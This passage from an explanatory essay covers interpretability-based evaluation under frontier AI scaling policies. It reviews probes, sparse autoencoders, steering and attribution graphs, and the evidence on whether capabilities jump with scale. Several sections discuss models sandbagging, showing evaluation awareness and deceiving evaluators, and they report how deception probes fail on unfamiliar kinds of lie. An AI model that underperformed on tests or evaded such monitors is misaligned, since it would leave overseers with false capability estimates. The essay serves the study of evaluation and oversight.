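# Interpretability evaluation before release under frontier AI scaling policies

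## Scaling policies and the tools for reading model internals

Many frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish a document that ties a model's abilities to the precautions the company will take with it. "Scaling policy" is a general name for these documents, which include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with one by December 2025.

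The tests behind these policies are almost entirely behavioural. Evaluators give a model questions or tasks and score the results. Interpretability is the study of how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour, and researchers call it "mechanistic" when they look for the parts that cause that behaviour. Some people in the field want developers to also examine a model's internals before release, partly because they hope to predict capability jumps, which are rises in ability much larger than the developer expected from earlier measurements. Whether that hope is reasonable depends on what a scaling policy needs from a test and what interpretability tools can do.

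### Threshold, test, safeguard, decision

A scaling policy specifies a level of dangerous ability (the capability threshold), how to determine whether a model has reached it, the protections the developer must have in place if it has, and what the developer will do if those protections are missing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes such rules as if-then commitments. In its example, if a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the developer adds stronger security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring.

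METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, set out this conditional logic early in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). In the paper's bioweapons example, monitoring and usage restrictions must work before the developer deploys the model, while security strong enough to stop thieves from taking the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) must work before the developer builds it. METR thought the conditional form would appeal both to people who fear catastrophe and to people who think it too early to worry, since the rule applies only if the dangerous ability appears. It also acknowledged a weakness in the approach, which depends on tests that catch early warning signs without constantly raising false alarms. METR did not assume that anyone could build such tests.

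The if-then form of scaling policies suggests a firmer commitment than most of them make. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that most policies hedge their pause commitments with phrases like "may consider", and that some explicitly leave the final judgement to company leadership. People therefore weigh a test result as evidence, and it rarely triggers a pause automatically.

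A sudden jump in test scores can leave a developer without the security its policy calls for. In a hypothetical case, a developer tests each new model on 100 laboratory-protocol problems. Its policy sets the threshold at 50 correct answers and calls for hardened security, which takes nine months to install, as soon as a model reaches 30. Three successive models score 4, 7 and 11. On that trend the next model should score about 16, so the developer doesn't start the installation, but the model scores 62 and the security is still nine months away.

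The developer has broken no rule. It can still refuse to release the model, so the deployment half of the policy still works. The security half has already failed, because the weights of a model well past the threshold are on servers that the company secured for a model scoring 11, and they will stay there for most of a year. An earlier trigger would have helped only if the developer had set it at 11 or below, and a trigger that low would be set off by a model that fails about eight problems in nine. More frequent testing narrows the gap, but every round costs money and a jump can still happen between two rounds.

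Those four scores have two possible explanations. The ability may have arrived between the third model and the fourth. Or the third model may already have been able to solve 40 problems, and the evaluators failed at elicitation, the effort to get a model to show its best performance. We can't tell which from the scores alone. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats a similar problem as a subject for research, because developers often discover unexpected capabilities and tendencies only after they have deployed a system.

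### Capability and propensity

An assessment of what a model can do may reveal almost nothing about what it tends to do, and vice versa. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, define a capability as something a model would usually succeed at if it tried, and propensities as its behavioural tendencies. A model may be able to teach someone to make a bioweapon and still refrain from doing so. Evaluators also cannot safely infer propensities from capabilities. *PropensityBench* (2025) placed models in agentic settings with dangerous tools, put them under pressure, and found that general capability was largely decoupled from safe conduct.

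Most policy thresholds concern capability, as do measurements of how performance grows with scale, experiments on small models, and studies of checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. An alignment assessment, in which a developer examines how its model is disposed to act, concerns propensity. Researchers train model organisms to have a known flaw so that they can test detection methods. These models concern capability if the flaw is a hidden skill, and propensity if it is a hidden goal.

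Sandbagging, which means performing below one's ability on a test, is a propensity that makes capability measurements unreliable. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that a model with a misaligned goal would probably have an incentive to sandbag. It cites experiments in which models already sandbagged in simple settings that rewarded it, and others in which models sometimes stated that they were being evaluated, a phenomenon called evaluation awareness.

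Each property can be studied through behaviour or through internals, which gives four kinds of assessment. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young judge that practically all the useful assessments are still behavioural, because researchers do not yet understand internals well enough to evaluate safety rigorously from them. But they mainly argue that a model's answers about hypothetical scenarios are a poor guide to what an agent built on the same model will do. The case for examining internals starts from this weakness in existing tests.

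### Opening the box

A black-box test uses only a model's inputs and outputs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that most outside evaluators currently have only this level of access. A white-box test also uses the model's internals. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) defines white-box access to include activations, gradients (which show how the output would respond to small internal changes) and the ability to retrain the model for the test. According to the same paper, this access makes it easier to reverse-engineer the model, possibly down to its weights. Running the tests on the developer's premises, or through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers, reduces this risk.

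Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes an input. A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each layer, computes a list of numbers for each token. One such list, written h, can have thousands of entries, and a single entry usually means little by itself. All the tools below are ways to get intelligible information out of h.

### Probes

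A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations. The linear kind computes one number:

score = w·h + b

The dot product w·h multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, and b shifts the total. To find w and b, researchers collect activations from examples with known labels, such as honest and deceptive replies, and fit w and b so that deceptive replies score high and honest ones low. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) calls this the dominant approach to detecting deception from internals. One can picture w as a direction in the space of possible activations and the score as a measure of how far h lies along it.

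The usual measure of success is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random scoring gives an AUROC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A high AUROC shows that the information is present at that layer, in a form simple enough for the probe to detect, on data resembling the training data. This information can be very useful. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural-network probes to tell lies from honest replies in four open-weight language models, and varied how much of each model the probes could use. With 3,000 transcripts but no hidden layers, the probes averaged an AUROC of 0.90. With one hidden layer, they averaged 0.92 on 100 transcripts and 0.98 on all 3,000. Nearly all the gain came from the layer closest to the output.

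Goyal and colleagues found that the probes did much worse on lies unlike those in the training data, which came from models instructed to deceive. On other kinds of lie, average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind, where a model under pressure gives a different answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions, the probes for two models scored 0.49 and 0.47, slightly below chance. More training data tended to make the transfer worse. They suggest, as a plausible explanation, that the probes had partly learned to recognise the instruction to lie.

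Other researchers are more hopeful, within limits. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* found that training probes on stylistically varied text restored AUROC to about 0.98 on styles absent from the training data. But handling an unfamiliar style is easier than handling an unfamiliar kind of deception, and the same study found that different kinds of deception overlap less inside larger models. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) found that, across 2,000 probes, the choice of system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model) accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance. It recommends that organisations match their probes to the specific threats they have in mind. This advice is much less useful to a developer who doesn't know which kind of deception to expect.

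A probe with a high AUROC can also be a poor alarm. One probe in *AgentDecept* (2026) detected falsification by AI agents with an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the cases when set to raise a false alarm on 2% of innocent turns, and 18.9% when set to 1%. Even at 1%, a long run would often trigger a false alarm. If false alarms were independent, a run of fifty innocent turns would have at least one about 40% of the time.

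A probe that finds nothing supports an even weaker conclusion. The information may sit at another layer or in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract, or the training examples may have taught the probe a different distinction from the intended one. Such failures are easy to misread when the result is below 0.5. A probe with such a result ranks examples backwards, so it is still responding to them, and reversing the sign of w would turn 0.374 into 0.626. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites an earlier report of 0.374 for prompted deception and remarks that such values invite the reading that the model has learned to hide what it knows or has stopped representing it.

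### Sparse autoencoders

A probe tests for something researchers have chosen in advance. Sparse autoencoders are the main attempt to list what a model represents without choosing what to look for first. Researchers developed them because most single neurons respond to many unrelated things. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei describes how Anthropic, the company he runs, encountered this problem and called it superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them.

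The method assumes that any one h mixes only a few concepts at a time. It approximates h as a sum of features, each a fixed direction d with a strength f that is usually zero:

h ≈ ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here m is much larger than the number of entries in h. As *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets out the method, an encoder computes the strengths from h, by a matrix multiplication and a simple nonlinear function, and a decoder rebuilds h from them. Training adjusts both to keep down a total of two terms:

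loss = reconstruction error + λ × (penalty for non-zero strengths)

The multiplier λ, or sparsity weight, controls how much accuracy is given up for simplicity. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) reports this trade-off in an appendix, using a dictionary of 8,192 features for Pythia-160M, a small open language model. As the researchers raised λ from 0.4 to 1.8, the average number of active features fell from about 160 to about 23, which makes each activation far easier for a person to read. The share of variance that the dictionary captured also fell, from 0.75 to 0.53, so even at the lowest weight it missed a quarter of the variation in the activations.

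After training, people or another AI model look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and give it a label. If a feature labelled "deception" activates during a safety test, evaluators have a lead they might never have thought to look for, but not yet a finding, because the label is a guess about what those texts have in common. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an imaginary translation model in whose training data all the doctors are men and there are no other men. On that data, a neuron that responds to "doctor" behaves exactly like one that responds to "male", so the data cannot show whether the mechanism is biased or harmless. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), automatic labels can score well even on random structure.

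Finding a feature is stronger evidence that a model has a concept than not finding one is that the model lacks it. The concept could lie in the part of h that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. The dictionary could also be too small. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized model of its time, and suspects that even a small model holds a billion concepts or more. Finally, the training text may never have activated the concept in the right way. Lee and colleagues cite a case in which a feature for refusing requests, found with chat-formatted text, failed to carry over when researchers fed the same model ordinary web text.

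### Steering

Probes and sparse autoencoders tell an observer what accompanies a behaviour. To find out what produces it, researchers have to change something. Steering does this by adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + αd

A positive α amplifies the concept d represents, and a negative α suppresses it. The direction d can come from a probe's weights, a sparse autoencoder's feature, or the average difference between two sets of activations. In its best-known demonstration, Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model then brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

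Joshi and colleagues sort interpretability evidence using computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, with refusal as their example. On the lowest rung, an observer finds that certain activations predict whether the model will refuse a request. This shows that refusal can be decoded from that layer, but not that the layer computes it, because something earlier in the network, perhaps a response to the word "bomb", could cause both the activations and the refusal. On the second rung, a researcher sets the activations to a new value and the refusal rate changes, which supports a causal claim under the conditions of the experiment. The top rung concerns what would have happened in a single past case, such as which change would have made the model refuse a prompt where a jailbreak succeeded. Evidence from one rung does not support claims on the next, and Joshi and colleagues complain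 that interpretability researchers often write as though it did.

The gap between the lower rungs matters in practice. Joshi and colleagues cite work in which a probe was highly accurate, yet steering along its direction did not reliably change behaviour. The reverse can also happen, because a strong enough push in almost any direction will disturb a model somehow. A positive steering result therefore shows only that this intervention, at this strength, altered this behaviour on these inputs. It leaves open whether the model ordinarily uses that direction, or uses only that one.

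A concept may still influence the model's behaviour when steering has no effect. The researcher may have steered too weakly or at the wrong layer, or the model may have several ways to produce the same behaviour. Lee and colleagues add that effects vary widely between inputs, so an average near zero can hide large changes in both directions.

Steering can be used in testing without strong claims about a model's mechanisms. An auditor who suspects that a hiring model discriminates by sex can swap "he" for "she" in an application, but the model may still respond to other words that imply the applicant's sex. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes this limit of black-box audits and instead uses steering vectors to vary the concept inside the model.

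### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs aim to show the sequence of steps a model takes. Each node is a feature that was active on a particular input, and each link has an estimate of how much one feature contributed to another. In the simplest linear case, this estimate is the strength of the first feature multiplied by the weight of the connection between the two. Following the strong links from the prompt to the answer gives a candidate account of how the model reached it. Amodei's example is the question of which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. A "Dallas" feature triggers a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" together with "capital" triggers "Austin". Steering can test this account, since suppressing "Texas" should weaken "Austin".

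If the check succeeds, researchers have a partial mechanism for one prompt or one family of prompts, but no proof that it is the only one, and their own choices may have shaped it. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) proposes a way to measure that danger for circuits, the groups of connected components behind a behaviour. Researchers would list all N analyses that a competent researcher could defend, run them, and find the share that agree on the most common conclusion, π* = max n/N, where n is the number of analyses behind a given conclusion. A regulator would accept the claim only if the share were high enough. The paper finds that circuit-level evidence is not robust to this kind of variation. This finding rests on one model and one task, with a second model planned but not yet run, so the size of the problem remains uncertain. The measure would be useful even if the finding turned out to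 be too pessimistic.

A graph that shows no suspicious path offers little reassurance. It misses whatever its underlying features miss, and it covers only the inputs that someone chose to trace. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic had found only a small number of circuits, by hand, out of what he expects are millions. Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) want mechanistic evidence to underpin audits and certification, but in *Interpretability as Alignment* they also warn of "explanation theater", their term for a compelling story that collapses under scrutiny.

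Lee and colleagues graded four families of methods on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. None clearly passed on all three. Sparse autoencoders failed on reproducibility and got a "maybe" on the other two, while probing passed only on reproducibility. Even that pass seems generous, because Lee and colleagues count robustness to new data as part of reproducibility, and performance in the lie-detection experiments dropped from 0.99 to 0.67.

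### Two things internals could be for

Amodei makes the best-known case for putting these tools into the release process. He wants a "brain scan" with a high probability of catching a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power and flaws that jailbreaks exploit, and of identifying the model's cognitive strengths and weaknesses. He thinks such scans will probably become a key part of how developers test and deploy their most capable models. He bet on a reliable version within five to ten years, and gave Anthropic the goal of detecting most model problems by 2027. He opposed making the scans compulsory at this stage because he thought nobody could yet say what a law should require, and asked instead that companies disclose how they use interpretability in testing. He also wrote that Anthropic hoped to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability, which is relevant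 when weighing his optimism. *AI Integrity* (2026), which is about backdoors and secret loyalties, recommends that developers run automated black-box and white-box tests at every checkpoint, but concedes that comprehensive audits of very large models are expensive.

Proposals like these bundle together two uses that make different demands on the tools.

One use of these tools is to check whether a behavioural test result is reliable. In the invented case, the evaluators would examine the third model while it scored 11 and look for signs that it recognised the test or had the answers and withheld them. A positive sign is useful even from an unreliable tool, because it gives the evaluators a reason to test again with more effort, and the second test can confirm or refute the suspicion. They most want to know whether this model would have scored higher had it not recognised the test, which is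 a counterfactual question, at the top of Pearl's ladder. Steering can partly answer it. The evaluators suppress the direction associated with recognising tests, run all 100 problems again, and compare the totals. If the score rises to 40, the original 11 was misleading, whatever the mechanism. If it stays at 11, the original score may have been accurate, or the evaluators may have suppressed the wrong direction.

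Tests commonly find nothing, and under a scaling policy the developer then goes ahead. The policy therefore relies on negative results, which all four tools support least well. This means that adding a white-box test can justify extra caution more easily than it can justify relaxing caution.

The other use is advance warning of capabilities that the model does not yet show. The evaluators would need an internal quantity that changed while the scores were still rising slowly from 4 to 11, early enough to leave nine months for the security work. They would also need to have chosen it beforehand, because a large model has millions of such quantities and some will have risen before any given jump by chance. A probe also learns from labelled examples, and none exist for an ability that no model has yet shown. The evaluators would have to use examples from simpler skills or smaller models, and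 hope that the probe transfers better than the lie detectors did. This effort is worthwhile only if capabilities sometimes jump in ways that ordinary test scores do not predict.

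## Whether capabilities jump

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) made the best-known claim that capabilities jump in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. They measured size mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, and then their score rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations and 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models followed the same pattern, with the rise at about 10²³ operations and 68 billion parameters.

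One of their cases shows that a model's failure on a task doesn't rule out success at a larger scale. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing on Word in Context, a test of word meaning, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be at fault. Google later trained PaLM without changing either, and scale alone was enough for it to beat chance at 540 billion parameters.

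### How scoring can create a jump

Wei and colleagues suspected that scoring partly explained the jumps. If evaluators give credit only when a long answer is exactly correct, they will miss steady improvement in its parts. On six of the tasks, the loss was already falling in models whose scores were still near chance. (Loss is the quantity that training reduces, and it is low when the model gives a high probability to the correct next token.) But Wei and colleagues thought this explanation was incomplete, because scores also jumped on many classification tasks, which don't require long answers.

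Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the suspicion into a general objection. Suppose the loss per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows. The probability of getting one token right is then

p(N) = exp(−(N/c)^α), with c > 0 and α < 0

which rises smoothly towards 1. If an answer consists of L tokens and errors are independent, the probability that the whole answer is correct is about p(N)^L. For large L, this stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply.

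The same arithmetic applies to a task with 20 steps, all of which must succeed:

| Success rate per step | Expected failed steps out of 20 | Success rate on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 6 | 0.08% |
| 0.80 | 4 | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |

The middle column falls steadily, without a jump. The last column rises from about 1% to about 36% as the success rate per step rises from 0.80 to 0.95. A small test makes the early part of the curve look even flatter. A model that succeeds on 70% of steps would score zero on a test of 100 such tasks more than 90% of the time, even though it can sometimes complete them.

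Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models with two kinds of arithmetic problem. When they counted wrong tokens instead of requiring a perfect answer, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more problems, even the smallest models beat chance. They also found that more than 92% of the cases earlier researchers had labelled emergent on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match with the target text, and the other gives full credit if the model's top choice is right and none otherwise.

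### Why a jump in task success still matters

If a model is helping someone with a dangerous procedure, nineteen correct steps out of twenty may achieve nothing, so the harm depends on the last column of the table. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* similarly argues that people ultimately care about the nonlinear metric for general capabilities. It adds that researchers may identify the smooth metric only after seeing the jump, too late to forecast it.

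Schaeffer and colleagues' objection does show that a sharp rise can be predictable. A developer who knows that a task has 20 steps and measures the success rate per step can work out roughly when the whole task will become feasible. This is a good reason to score steps as well as outcomes. But the calculation is fragile, because errors are not really independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, and a model may be able to notice a mistake and try again. A model with a success rate of 0.80 per step would complete the whole task about 1% of the time. If a checking tool let the same model detect every failed step and retry it once, its effective rate per step would be 0.96, and it would complete the task 44% of the time.

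Better scoring will not explain every jump either. The hypothetical developer described earlier saw scores of 4, 7, 11 and then 62 out of 100. If each of the 100 problems had 20 independent steps, those scores would correspond to success rates per step of about 0.85, 0.88, 0.90 and 0.98. Extending the first three rates gives a forecast score of about 17 for the fourth model. That is hardly better than the forecast of 16 from the raw scores, so something else must have happened between the third model and the fourth.

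Even a score of 1% may offer little protection, because someone who can recognise a correct answer doesn't need the model to be reliable. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that language models often produce at least one correct answer to a complex task if given enough attempts. With a 1% success rate and independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 63%.

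### What later experiments settled

Later researchers have accepted the scoring explanation for some jumps but not for all of them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) reach this conclusion in their survey of mechanistic interpretability, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, because researchers have also found sharp changes in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and in models' internals. They consider it an open problem to determine which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in mechanism.

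An early piece of this evidence came from *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), which rescored checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval. Instead of accuracy, it used the probability the model gave the correct choice and the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer. Under both of these measures, as under accuracy, performance started to improve only once the pretraining loss (the loss in the main phase of training, on general text) fell below a certain level.

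*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) seems to offer the best reconciliation so far. Most scaling studies train one model of each size. Zhao and colleagues trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using hundreds of random seeds to set the starting weights and the order of the data, and then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters: some models handled the longer numbers well and others failed badly. As the models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, while the share of successful runs rose gradually. The clusters remained when they replaced exact matching with a continuous measure, the worst loss on any one token of the answer.

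On this account, the jump is real for an individual model, which either learned the skill or didn't, but the probability of learning it mostly changes smoothly with size. The exception is a minimum size below which no training run succeeds. In the addition experiments, that minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded. A developer who trains one model per generation gets only one result at each size, so several low scores followed by a high one could be partly luck.

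Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in a language model with half a billion parameters. They reset its final attention layer and output layer 80 times, each time continuing training on news text mixed with exam questions. When the questions made up 10% of the mixture, one group of models scored near zero on MMLU and another scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. All the copies of a model three times larger scored around the guessing rate or better. The low group had failed to learn the multiple-choice format, so the split reflects the ability to answer in the required form more than it reflects knowledge. The result also comes from partly reset models, because training large models from scratch dozens of times would cost too much. Nobody knows how much results would vary between random seeds for frontier models.

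Jumps are only one way a forecast can fail. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 of them, or 39%. On the rest, performance fell with scale, rose and fell, showed no trend, was too noisy to interpret, or followed an S-shaped curve that is hard to extrapolate. Predictability also depended on the set-up. Performance on one common-sense quiz changed predictably with scale in one study but erratically in another that used the same training text with a different model architecture, prompt format and number of answer choices. Evaluators therefore cannot assume that a task found predictable in one set-up will be predictable in another.

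Some of the irregularity comes from careless experiments. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, tried to forecast the loss of larger models from models with 4 to 34 million parameters. They could see no trend when they tried only 4 combinations of training settings at each size, but the forecast became accurate with 256. However, they were forecasting loss, and the literature they review suggests that better metrics reduce the irregularity in task performance without eliminating it.

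They also rely on an earlier finding that models trained on the same data tend to have the same capabilities at the same pretraining loss, even when nobody can tell in advance what those capabilities will be. Developers can use this finding to compare two models, but not to predict what will appear at a loss that no model has yet reached. Zhao and colleagues' results also suggest caution, since runs that differ only in their seed can end up with different skills. If those runs reached the same loss, then models with the same loss don't always have the same capabilities.

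### Many small jumps under one smooth curve

A smooth loss curve might seem to show that nothing sudden happens inside the model. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, showed that it need not. They suppose that predicting text requires a long list of separate skills and facts, which they call quanta, and that a model has either learned a given quantum or not. Some quanta are useful more often than others, and a well-trained model learns the most useful ones first. The k-th quantum on the list helps with a fraction of examples

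pₖ ∝ k^−(α+1)

where α is now positive, so each quantum is rarer than the one before. Suppose that learning a quantum lowers the loss from b to a on the examples that use it. The average loss of a model that has learned the first n quanta then depends on how many examples still call for a missing one. Adding up pₖ for every k above n gives a total roughly proportional to n^−α, so

Lₙ ≈ a + C·n^−α

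where C is a constant. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the model's size, and the loss follows a smooth power law in size. Researchers see this kind of curve in practice, and here it consists entirely of abrupt steps.

Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. Each subtask is to determine whether three particular digits in a string of 100 zeros and ones add up to an odd or even number. They set α to 0.4, which makes the most common subtask about a third of all examples and the hundredth about one in 1,800. Small networks learned individual subtasks suddenly, at different sizes and different times, while the average loss fell smoothly. Mastering the hundredth subtask lowers the average loss by less than a tenth of a percent of its starting value. By the same logic, a model could learn a dangerous skill that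 few training texts require without visibly changing the loss curve.

Real language models fit the theory only partly. In the Pythia family of open models, the average loss of the six smallest followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083, but that of the largest did not. If the theory holds with that exponent, doubling a model's size doubles the number of quanta it has learned but lowers the reducible part of the loss by only about 6%. Michaud and colleagues found some tokens on which the loss fell suddenly at one size, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. They suggest that several quanta contribute to each prediction. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because both smooth and sudden improvements can count as support.

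Later work has supported parts of the quantization model. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, grouped examples whose loss changed in similar ways during training and found breakthroughs in arithmetic and English text that the average loss had hidden. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derived a power-law distribution of subtasks from a model of the data, but it suggests that networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the quantization model accurately predicts how loss falls with the number of parameters but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps. The theory is useful here mainly because it shows that skills can appear suddenly while average loss falls smoothly, so a smooth loss curve is not enough to predict whether a particular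 skill will arrive suddenly.

### Two records from 2026

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. In *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Epoch AI reports that the frontier score rose from 150 with the release of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 with the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, close to the 14 points a year that Epoch AI reports for the period since September 2024.

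On ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, scores jumped between two OpenAI models. The benchmark puts a model into unfamiliar interactive puzzles and leaves it to work out the rules and the goal. Scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects the model to the test. With the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI was still explaining Sol's low scores in late July and launched Astra on 3 September.

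The larger jump that many people saw, from 7.8% to 99.9%, compares scores from two different harnesses. The 99.9% came from the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100%, but it also used a provider adapter, so the same caution applies. ARC Prize's president called Astra a "meaningful step change", as quoted in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. His remark comes from OpenAI's own launch announcement, but a 55-point rise with the harness held constant supports it.

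The steady index is compatible with the jump on ARC-AGI-3, because averaging over many tests smooths out a sudden gain on one of them, much as average loss smooths over quanta. A developer with a threshold for one dangerous ability would be unwise to take comfort from a steady aggregate trend.

Scores also depend on the harness. Astra gained 37 points when ARC Prize moved it to the Provider Adapter, and TNW reports that it still scored 96.7% there with its reasoning effort set to none. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes tripling GPT-5.6's earlier score by retaining its reasoning and condensing its context. With these settings, which were not used for its 7.8% score, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first.

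### Four sources of surprise

A surprising score can come from an ability that formed during a training run, an ability that first appeared in a new generation of model, a gain from later training or tools, or an existing ability that evaluators had failed to elicit. How much interpretability is likely to help differs greatly among these cases.

Interpretability has the best chance of detecting unelicited ability, because whatever produces the ability is already inside the model during the test. The models that could not answer MMLU questions in the right format are a harmless example, since they may have known the answers, while sandbagging is a worrying one. In both cases, a probe might find the correct answer in the activations when the model gives a wrong one, which would be a reason to test again with more effort.

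Interpretability has much less to find when a capability gain comes from tools, because a new harness leaves the model's weights unchanged. Evaluators might find that a model represents the rules of a puzzle correctly and suspect that a memory aid would help it. But once they had thought of the memory aid, it would be simpler to try it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* points out that, within a lab, deploying a new elicitation method is a deliberate choice, so the developer has a chance to run tests first. After release, outsiders also make that choice.

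Later training changes the weights. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that it can substantially shift performance on tasks with no additional pretraining compute. Researchers can compare a model's internals before and after this training. Barez and colleagues cite work in which signals available before fine-tuning predicted how well aligned the resulting model would be, but this work concerns propensity, and forecasting a dangerous skill would need separate evidence.

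A new generation is also difficult because the old model may contain no trace of the skill, leaving no mechanism for interpretability tools to find. The old model can also mislead evaluators about which methods work. Wei and colleagues report that chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out intermediate steps, beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with about 10²³ operations. A team that tried it on a smaller model would have dismissed it. Barez and colleagues describe a more promising approach, in which researchers train small models directly on the task so that the ability appears in weaker models than it otherwise would. Researchers used the way this shift varies with the amount of training data to predict whether the ability would appear in models trained with up to four times more compute. They based the prediction only on the models' performance, not their internals.

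Once training of the new model is under way, its checkpoints can be studied, and their internals might give some warning of a jump. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tracked simple skills, such as continuing a repeated sequence, in Pythia models with ten random seeds at each size. The skills appeared abruptly and at different times in different runs, though earlier on average in larger models. The researchers then took attention patterns, which determine the earlier tokens a model draws on, from the first checkpoint with a skill and inserted them into the checkpoint just before it. The earlier checkpoint then showed most of the skill. Much of what the model needed was therefore already in place, but the missing piece seems to have arrived as suddenly as the skill, so monitoring only for that piece would have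 given little warning.

Other mechanisms form more slowly. In grokking, a small model memorises its training examples long before it can handle new ones, and the mechanism for handling new ones grows gradually in between. Barez and colleagues also cite language models in which an internal structure formed before the corresponding skill improved. In nearly all such studies, however, researchers analysed the finished mechanism first and then searched earlier checkpoints for signs of it. A developer who wants a warning can't do this, because the mechanism hasn't finished forming yet.

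## Small-model experiments in which internal change came before visible skill

The hope that a model's internals could give early warning comes mainly from experiments on small networks that researchers could analyse almost completely. Most of the influential experiments date from 2022 to 2024. They differ in how early the internal change came and in how much the researchers had to know beforehand to see it.

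### Grokking

Alethea Power and colleagues first reported grokking in 2022, in networks trained on small arithmetic problems. After such a network memorises its training examples, its accuracy on new ones stays low for a long time and then rises sharply.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what happens during that period. They trained a one-layer transformer, a very small version of the kind of network behind today's language models, to add two numbers modulo 113. The answer is the remainder after dividing their sum by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network trained on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions for 40,000 passes, or epochs. The researchers used weight decay, a standard technique that keeps shrinking the weights unless the training data pushes them back up. Accuracy on the other 70% of questions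 stayed low until about epoch 10,000 and then rose to almost 100%.

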